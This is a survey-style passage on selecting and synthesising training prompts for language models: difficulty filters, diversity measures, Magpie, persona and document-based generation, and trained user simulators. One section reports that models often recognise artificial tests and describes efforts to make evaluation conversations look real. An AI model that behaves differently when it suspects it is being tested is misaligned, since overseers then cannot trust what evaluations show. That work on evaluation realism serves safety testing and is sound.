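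*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) examined training sets of 500 to 10,000 examples. The most reliable way to measure their similarity to the target examples was to compare gradients, the directions in which training on each example would move the model's parameters. Sets closer to the target by this measure consistently gave a lower loss on the target examples. But a lower loss didn't always mean better answers. When the researchers trained on the closest examples by each measure, a method based on embeddings, which takes less compute, did better than the gradient method on four of five tasks, despite its higher loss.

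Similarity selection helped most with small sets, and random sampling often caught up as the sets grew. Nayak and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much selection can outperform random sampling. Part of the limit shrinks as the training set grows, but another part depends on how different the pool is from the target and doesn't shrink. This could explain why Ivison and colleagues still found an advantage with over a million examples. Their pool was mostly FLAN and Open Orca, so even a large random sample had the wrong proportions. The proof assumes a simpler model than a neural network, so it supports the general pattern but not any particular number.

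### Selecting by difficulty

Difficulty means different things in the two kinds of training. For supervised fine-tuning, one common score is instruction-following difficulty:

IFD = (average loss on the response, given the prompt) / (average loss on the response alone).

An IFD near 1 means that the prompt hardly helps the model predict the response. The prompt may be difficult, or the response may be unrelated to it. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on the 326,000 examples with the highest IFD, it scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval but 17.0 on SQuAD. Its average was 35.7, far below the average with random sampling. Choosing the examples that the model predicted least well gave an average of 36.6.

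In reinforcement learning, a prompt's difficulty is the share of attempts that fail, and developers have a better reason to select by it, since the model learns nothing when all its attempts have the same result. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of this in eight attempts is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

It is 0.8% for a prompt that the model solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time.

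*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a typical filter. A weak model and a strong one each attempt every problem 16 times. The developers discard a problem if the weak model solves it at least 15 times, since it is too easy, or if the strong model never solves it, since its answer key may be wrong.

*QUBRIC* (2026) extends this to open-ended prompts, using written criteria to decide whether a response passes. The researchers kept prompts with pass rates between 20% and 50%. Without this filter, the score on Arena Hard's hard prompts fell by 6.8 points. Keeping prompts with pass rates between 10% and 30% instead also gave worse results, but this left less than half as many prompts, so the smaller number may explain the drop rather than the prompts being too difficult.

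Filters based on difficulty go out of date as the model improves. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) compares selecting prompts by their past results with a fresh check of their difficulty, and most prompts that passed only the first were fairly easy. *DARE* (2026) proposes choosing medium-difficulty prompts most often but keeping some easy and hard ones, so that the model is less likely to forget easy skills and still practises hard ones.

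None of these filters depends on how often users send each kind of prompt. If a model always fails at a common kind of request, the filter removes those prompts and the model isn't trained on them. A developer would first have to use demonstrations to teach the model to handle such requests. *LearnAlign* (2025) reports that training only on questions of medium difficulty worked nearly as well as training on all the data, and that also choosing questions representative of the rest worked better than using all the data.

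### Where random sampling holds its own

Random sampling is hard to beat when the pool is large and already has roughly the right contents. Xia and colleagues tested published selection methods on OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of about a million examples from 16 sources, and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Almost none of the methods did significantly better than random sampling. The researchers tested only methods in which language models score the data without help from a stronger model such as GPT-4, because they considered using a stronger model too expensive at this scale.

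In a smaller experiment, reported in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers scored 62,562 reasoning examples for how well structured they were and trained a model on the best 15,607. That model scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a model trained on a random sample of the same size and 69.5 for one trained on the whole pool. The researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than two points.

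Scoring individual examples seems to work better when the pool is small and comes from one source. *The Harder The Better* (2025) reports that choosing about 2,600 harder examples from Alpaca worked better than choosing at random. But the examples with the highest scores may all be alike. With 1% of the Tülu 3 sample, *Rethinking Data Selection* found that training on the least predictable examples led to a result of 11.5 on a set of reasoning problems, compared with 47.4 for random examples. With 5%, the gap had almost closed.

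A developer can also combine the two approaches. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compares training sets made entirely of high-scoring examples with sets that are half high-scoring and half random. The mixture did better in three of five instruction-tuning experiments. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searches for the best combination of selection steps. On reasoning tests, models trained on the resulting sets scored 1.8 to 3.7 points higher than models trained on the full pool, but the search takes extra compute.

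### Two measures of diversity

A developer who has chosen a set may want a number for how diverse it is. If the prompts have tags or belong to clusters, one measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is each group's share. Raising e to the power H turns this into an effective number of groups. For the shares of 70%, 25% and 5%, it is 2.1. Flattening with a power of 0.5 raises it to 2.7, and equal shares give the maximum of 3.

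Entropy treats any two groups as completely different, even if one is letters to landlords and the other is emails to landlords. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines a measure that needs no groups, only a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of prompts. The similarities form a table K with n rows and columns, and the score is

Vendi score = e^(−Σ λ log λ),

where the λ are the eigenvalues of K/n. (Eigenvalues are numbers that show how much of the table's content lies along each of its independent directions.) Take two letters to landlords with a similarity of 0.8 and a chess question unrelated to either. The eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.33 and 0.07, and the score is 2.35, so the set is about as diverse as 2.35 unrelated prompts. If the two letters were identical, the score would be 1.89.

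*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures on sets of Wikipedia sentences built to vary in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how different the topics were. The popular measure, the average distance between all pairs, did worse than several others. Graph Entropy, which links the texts into a network, did best overall, followed by the Vendi score. Results also depended on the embeddings. Embeddings that represent writing style, for example, can't be used to measure variety of subject.

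### Whether diversity scores predict results

A diversity measure can be accurate and still be a poor guide to which training set works best. Yang and colleagues compared 11 existing measures with the performance of models trained on 53 sets of 10,000 examples. Entropy over clusters had a correlation with performance of 0.86 for Llama 3 8B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Vendi score's correlations were 0.78 and 0.60. Measures based on vocabulary had weak negative correlations for both models.

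The sets full of duplicates make this task easier, because almost any sensible measure should give them a low score. The sets chosen by random sampling and by four methods designed for diversity are harder to tell apart. The set with the second-highest Vendi score among these five gave the worst result for Llama, though the Vendi score ranked the five in nearly the right order for Qwen. Yang and colleagues' own measure, NovelSum, had correlations of 0.97 and 0.90, but it has several adjustable settings, and changing one of them lowered the 0.97 to as low as 0.55.

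In *From Macro to Micro* (AAAI 2026), Li, Li and colleagues separated the diversity of prompts from that of responses. They had one model respond to 117,000 prompts so that the quality of the responses would vary less. From these examples they built training sets of a fixed size, ranging from the least to the most diverse they could make. They measured diversity in whole texts (by topic), in parts of texts (by tag) and in individual tokens. The table shows how many points a fitted line rises from the least to the most diverse set. A score of 50 means the model did as well as one trained on 10,000 random examples.

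| What they varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of prompts | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of prompts | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in prompts | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Tags were more useful than broad topics for choosing prompts, but the benefit of both shrank as the training sets grew, probably because larger sets contain most kinds of prompt anyway. Unusual words in prompts didn't help. Varied vocabulary in the responses had the largest effect, and this effect remained when the researchers kept the responses to nearly the same length. However, the model that wrote the responses also judged the results, so it may have favored models whose responses resembled its own.

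Scores computed from the prompts' wording were poor predictors of the model's performance. Token entropy had a correlation of only 0.04 with performance. The strongest positive correlation was 0.42, for a measure of how much the prompts' wording overlaps. More overlap means less variety, so choosing prompts for varied wording would, if anything, have produced a slightly worse model.

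## Prompts written by models, and simulated users

Selection methods can only choose among prompts a developer already has. If the pool lacks some kind of request, the developer can have a language model write it. Such synthetic prompts are cheap. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of a thousand prompts with responses at between $0.12 and $1.10, depending on the model, and almost all of that is for the responses. On one server, writing three million prompts took about an hour and a half, and answering them took 50 hours.

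Synthetic prompts can also keep strangers from reading users' messages, although a generator trained on real prompts may still need differential privacy. And they can supply requests that logs lack, such as the ethical dilemmas that Anthropic generated for its safety training. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's software for generating data, reports that the Japanese company NTT DATA expanded 450 legal examples into more than 138,000. Training on them raised its model's question-answering accuracy from 15.3% to 79.3%.

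### Seeds, empty turns and personas

The early method was to show a model example tasks and ask for more. *Self-Instruct* (2022) started from 175 seed tasks, 25 of them classification tasks. Alpaca's developers used the same number of seeds to generate 52,000 instructions, or about 300 per seed. The results depend heavily on the seeds, and Xu and colleagues point out that the new instructions are often too similar to the old ones.

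Magpie needs no seed prompts. It gives a chat model only the chat template's marker for the start of a user's message and lets it continue. Because the model predicts text, it writes what a user might say, such as a question about what material to use for a nest. The software then sends that message back as an ordinary prompt for the model to answer. Random sampling produces a different message each time, and the researchers collected four million this way.

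Magpie's success is a little surprising, since developers usually leave the words of prompts out of the training objective. Xu and colleagues suspect that models retain something about the distribution of their training prompts anyway. If so, Magpie partly recovers another developer's choice of prompts, including its gaps. More than half of the prompts in one Magpie set are requests for information, whereas WildChat's users mostly wanted help with writing. Less than 1% of Magpie's data is potentially harmful. The set also had little mathematics, and a model trained on it scored 47.9 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Adding 150,000 generated mathematics, coding and reasoning examples raised the score to 63.1.

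A developer can also describe an imaginary person and ask a model what that person would type, as the Tülu team did. Some persona collections come from web text. NVIDIA instead builds its American personas from census tables, so that ages and occupations occur in realistic combinations. It uses them for general chat and safety data. *Persona Generators* (2026) aims instead to cover unusual users as well as average ones.

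Personas add less variety than one might expect. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two persona-based prompt sets with two that people wrote. One of its measures was how much a file of prompts shrinks when compressed, since repeated phrases make a file shrink more. Tülu 3's persona prompts shrank by a factor of 3.20 and Dolly's human-written prompts by a factor of 2.58.

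Both persona sets scored worse than both human-written sets on all five measures. But the measures mostly concern wording, and in the selection experiments described earlier, varied wording in prompts improved the models only slightly.

Kambhatla and colleagues also had models answer 100 creative prompts in the voices of 100 personas. Responses were as varied when the persona was just "a PR manager" as when it was a longer description of the same manager's expertise. The test concerned responses rather than prompts, but it suggests that a developer gains little by making each persona more elaborate.

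### From a web page to a prompt

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, start from documents instead. They gathered 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, mostly of real users, and removed near-duplicates. A model scored the remaining 690,000 opening prompts on seven criteria, such as whether the prompt is specific and whether it needs problem-solving. They used the 29,000 prompts that met all seven as patterns for new ones. For each of these, they found a related web page and had a model imagine who might have written the prompt and why.

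They then reversed the process. A model reads a new web page, imagines a user and a motive, and writes the request. One of their examples went through these steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Web page | An advert for a home-care company in Connecticut, which breaks off just before it lists what the basic cleaning package includes |
| User | A family caregiver |
| Motive | To find the best cleaning package for an elderly relative's needs and budget |
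| Prompt | A request to adapt the basic package to the relative's needs and budget, with a cost-benefit analysis |

The situation is believable, and few dataset writers would have thought of it. But the prompt gives no prices, no budget and no description of what the relative needs. The researchers had told the model to make every prompt answerable without other sources, but this prompt isn't. A good response would ask for the missing facts. If the model writing the training response makes up a price instead, a model trained on that example learns to make up facts too.

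The finished set, SynthQuestions, has a million prompts. Starting from documents seems to help. A model trained on 100,000 of these prompts scored 15.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with about 10.7 for a model trained on the same number of prompts generated directly from the real examples.

The method also produces unusually demanding prompts. Before filtering, 45% of the generated prompts met all seven criteria, compared with about 4% of the real ones. The researchers regard prompts that fail the most basic criteria as unclear or ambiguous and excluded them from both the examples and the final set, though users will keep sending such prompts.

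Synthetic and human prompt sets overlap in variety of wording. Zhu and colleagues measured how long a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. WildChat, a log of real conversations, scored 86.6, compared with 77.2 for SynthQuestions and between 53 and 74 for seven other synthetic sets. But LMSYS-Chat-1M, also a log of real conversations, scored 59.9, below the synthetic set Alpaca.

### Better prompts or better answers

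Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on Magpie and on WildChat. The Magpie model scored 25.1 on AlpacaEval 2, and the WildChat model scored 14.6 despite training on more than twice as many conversations. Magpie's synthetic prompts may not explain the whole gap, because the responses also differed. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Magpie's came from a newer Llama model.

*WILDCHAT-50M* shows how much the choice of model writing the responses can matter. It collected new responses to WildChat's prompts from more than 50 models, then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations each, changing only the model that had written the responses. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 13.4 with responses from Cohere's Command R+ to 41.0 with responses from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. That range is more than twice the gap between Magpie and WildChat, although the numbers aren't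 directly comparable because Magpie used a different judge. Scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning changed far less. The trained models closely copied their teachers' formatting, and the researchers think clarity, thoroughness and tone explain much of the difference.

A fairer test of the prompts uses the same model to answer both sets. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) did this with prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from Magpie. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of examples and tested it on MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10.

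| Model that wrote the responses | Examples | Magpie prompts | Human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Models trained on human prompts scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher, a difference much larger than the variation between repeated tests. Some of the advantage may come from selection, because Ma and colleagues chose the examples with the best-rated responses from a pool of about 450,000. MT-Bench also has only 80 questions. Still, this is the best evidence here that real prompts are worth having when a developer can generate equally good responses to real and model-written prompts.

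The same study suggests that the responses matter more than whether humans wrote the prompts. The model scored about 4.1 when trained on the log's original answers and 6.8 when trained on new answers from Llama 3.1 405B, a gain about four times that from human prompts.

Real prompts didn't always give better results. With OLMo 2 as the base model, training on a multi-turn Magpie set with synthetic follow-ups gave a score of 6.85, compared with 6.49 for the human prompts. The model trained on human prompts did better on first questions but much worse on follow-ups, probably because Ma and colleagues had kept only each user's opening message.

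Zhu and colleagues similarly compared four sets of synthetic prompts. One model answered 100,000 prompts from each set, and the researchers used the answers for preference tuning. SynthQuestions led to a win rate of 33.8% on AlpacaEval 2, and the other three sets led to win rates between 28% and 29%. The choice of synthetic prompts therefore matters even when the same model answers them, although SynthQuestions may have had an advantage because the starting model had already trained on it.

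### Responses from several models

If one model writes all the responses, a model trained on them may inherit its habits. *WILDCHAT-50M* tested mixtures of responses from different models and found no benefit on its benchmarks. Training on a mixture gave about the average of the results from training on each model's responses alone.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) examines how the source of training responses affects the variety of a model's writing. The study paired Dolly's human-written prompts with responses from people, from one Llama model or from four different models. It then measured the perplexity of the trained models' writing under the original Llama model, where higher perplexity means less predictable text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 1.26 after training on Llama's own responses, 1.38 after training on responses from four models,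 and 2.68 after training on human responses. Using several models added some variety, but much less than using human responses.

These two studies are compatible, because a model can write less predictably without scoring higher on a benchmark. Schaffelder and Gatt also found that fine-tuning on either human or synthetic responses could weaken a model's refusals, but the models trained on synthetic responses tended to give better-written answers to harmful requests, which makes those answers more usable.

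### Variety in requests for tools

Synthetic requests to agents can lack variety in their details as well as their wording. A model asked to write questions about share prices, for example, tends to choose famous companies such as Apple. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, built a generator to counter this. It proposes several candidates, removes unrealistic ones, and keeps those that score highest for adding diversity to the set so far. It then uses the scores to write better instructions for the next round. The generator chooses the tool and the details before it writes the matching request.

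A model trained on the resulting data was about seven percentage points more accurate on a standard test of tool use than models trained on equally large sets from two earlier methods. The researchers varied both wording and details, so the result doesn't show which helped more. When they pushed for variety in every step of requests that needed several tools, too many of the combinations became implausible.

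Their generator deliberately leaves necessary facts out of some requests, as in "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow", which has no destination. So synthetic prompts can be incomplete in a useful way, provided that someone instructs the generator to omit facts.

### Simulated users

Fixed prompts stay the same whatever the model replies. This is a problem even for *WILDCHAT-50M*, because WildChat users wrote their follow-ups in reply to GPT's answers. A complaint about GPT's first draft may make no sense after another model's draft. A user simulator avoids this by writing each new message in response to the conversation so far.

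Most researchers simulate users by telling an assistant model to act as one. Assistants do this badly because they state everything clearly, accept whatever the other side suggests and rarely end the conversation. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model called UserLM to predict the user's side of WildChat conversations. It receives a general statement of what the user wants, along with the conversation so far, and writes the user's next message or a marker that ends the conversation. The researchers kept the statement vague because a simulator given every detail would only repeat those details.

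Naous and colleagues compared two models as simulated users, UserLM (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. UserLM stayed in the user's role 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. Software that detects AI writing rated UserLM's opening messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

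The choice of simulator also changed how well an assistant scored. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on mathematics and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did. Faults in UserLM may explain part of the drop. It conveyed about 76% of the necessary information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands that weren't in the original task. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but none attempted the same tasks, so it is unclear which score is closer to what the assistant would achieve with them.

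### Whether realistic simulators train better assistants

Suh and colleagues tested user simulators by training assistants with them. They started from a Qwen assistant with 3 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning with the same judges and scoring rules, changing only the simulated user. They then compared each trained assistant with the original on WildBench, and compared two of the trained assistants in a study where 283 people worked on pieces of writing.

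| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original on WildBench | Wins against the original with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant told to act as a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, but with a real opening message | 59.9% | – |
| Assistant told to act as a user with a given manner, such as impatience | 61.3% | – |
| Model trained on WildChat's user messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the simplest simulator produced no detectable benefit for real people. The assistant had instead adapted to that simulator, scoring 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with it but 72.9 with the simulator trained on WildChat. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator scored 88.7 with the simplest simulator and 82.5 with the WildChat one.

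A larger simulator helped only if it was trained on real users' conversations. The win rate on WildBench rose to 75.0% with a 32-billion-parameter simulator trained on WildChat, while larger role-playing models brought no significant gain. The benefit was greatest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on following the user's wishes.

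WildBench comes from the same source as the best simulator's training data, so it probably makes that simulator look better than it is. The study with real people doesn't have this problem, and its result is smaller but still clear. But it covered only three kinds of writing, and a 3-billion-parameter assistant has more to learn about conversation than a frontier model.

### Realistic wording in automated tests

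Models often recognise artificial tests, and more natural prompts might make the tests harder to spot. In 2026, researchers tried this with Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations. They trained models to turn a short description into a message like those in WildChat, and let Petri use such a model to write its user messages.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model a test conversation beside a real one and asked which was the test. With the generator, the judge mistook Petri's opening messages for real ones 47% of the time, up from 23%. Random guessing would give 50%. But complete conversations were no more convincing than before, because the judge still treated the harmful situations and the way the conversations escalated as signs of a test. The researchers concluded that the generator in its current form wasn't worth adding to Petri, and that improving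 the scenarios would probably help more than improving individual messages. They tested only five scenarios, all about flattery and excessive agreement, so better wording might matter more in scenarios about other behaviors.

### What a generator has to be told

Synthetic prompts are most useful when a developer can identify what is missing from the training data. A developer who suspects that a model refuses harmful requests only in plain chat can generate harmful requests that involve tool use. These don't have to sound exactly like real users' requests to distinguish a rule of refusing harmful requests everywhere from a rule of refusing them only in plain chat. Synthetic prompts can also cover a new product feature, or a rare language if the generating model writes it well.

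Model-written prompts are much less useful for finding out what is missing. A developer can't learn from a generator how often people will ask for something, and so still needs real prompts to estimate importance weights. Census-based personas don't solve this, because they match the general population rather than chatbot users and include no record of what those users ask.

Suppose the tenants' charity has three real messages about lock-outs and generates 200 more from them. Most of the generated messages will probably say when the landlord changed the locks and whether the tenant has a lease, since those facts make a request complete. A tenant who has just been locked out might send only "he changed the locks what do i do". The charity could delete such facts from half of the generated messages and write responses that ask for them. It should also keep later real messages out of training,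 because they are the only way to check whether the generated messages prepared the model for real tenants.
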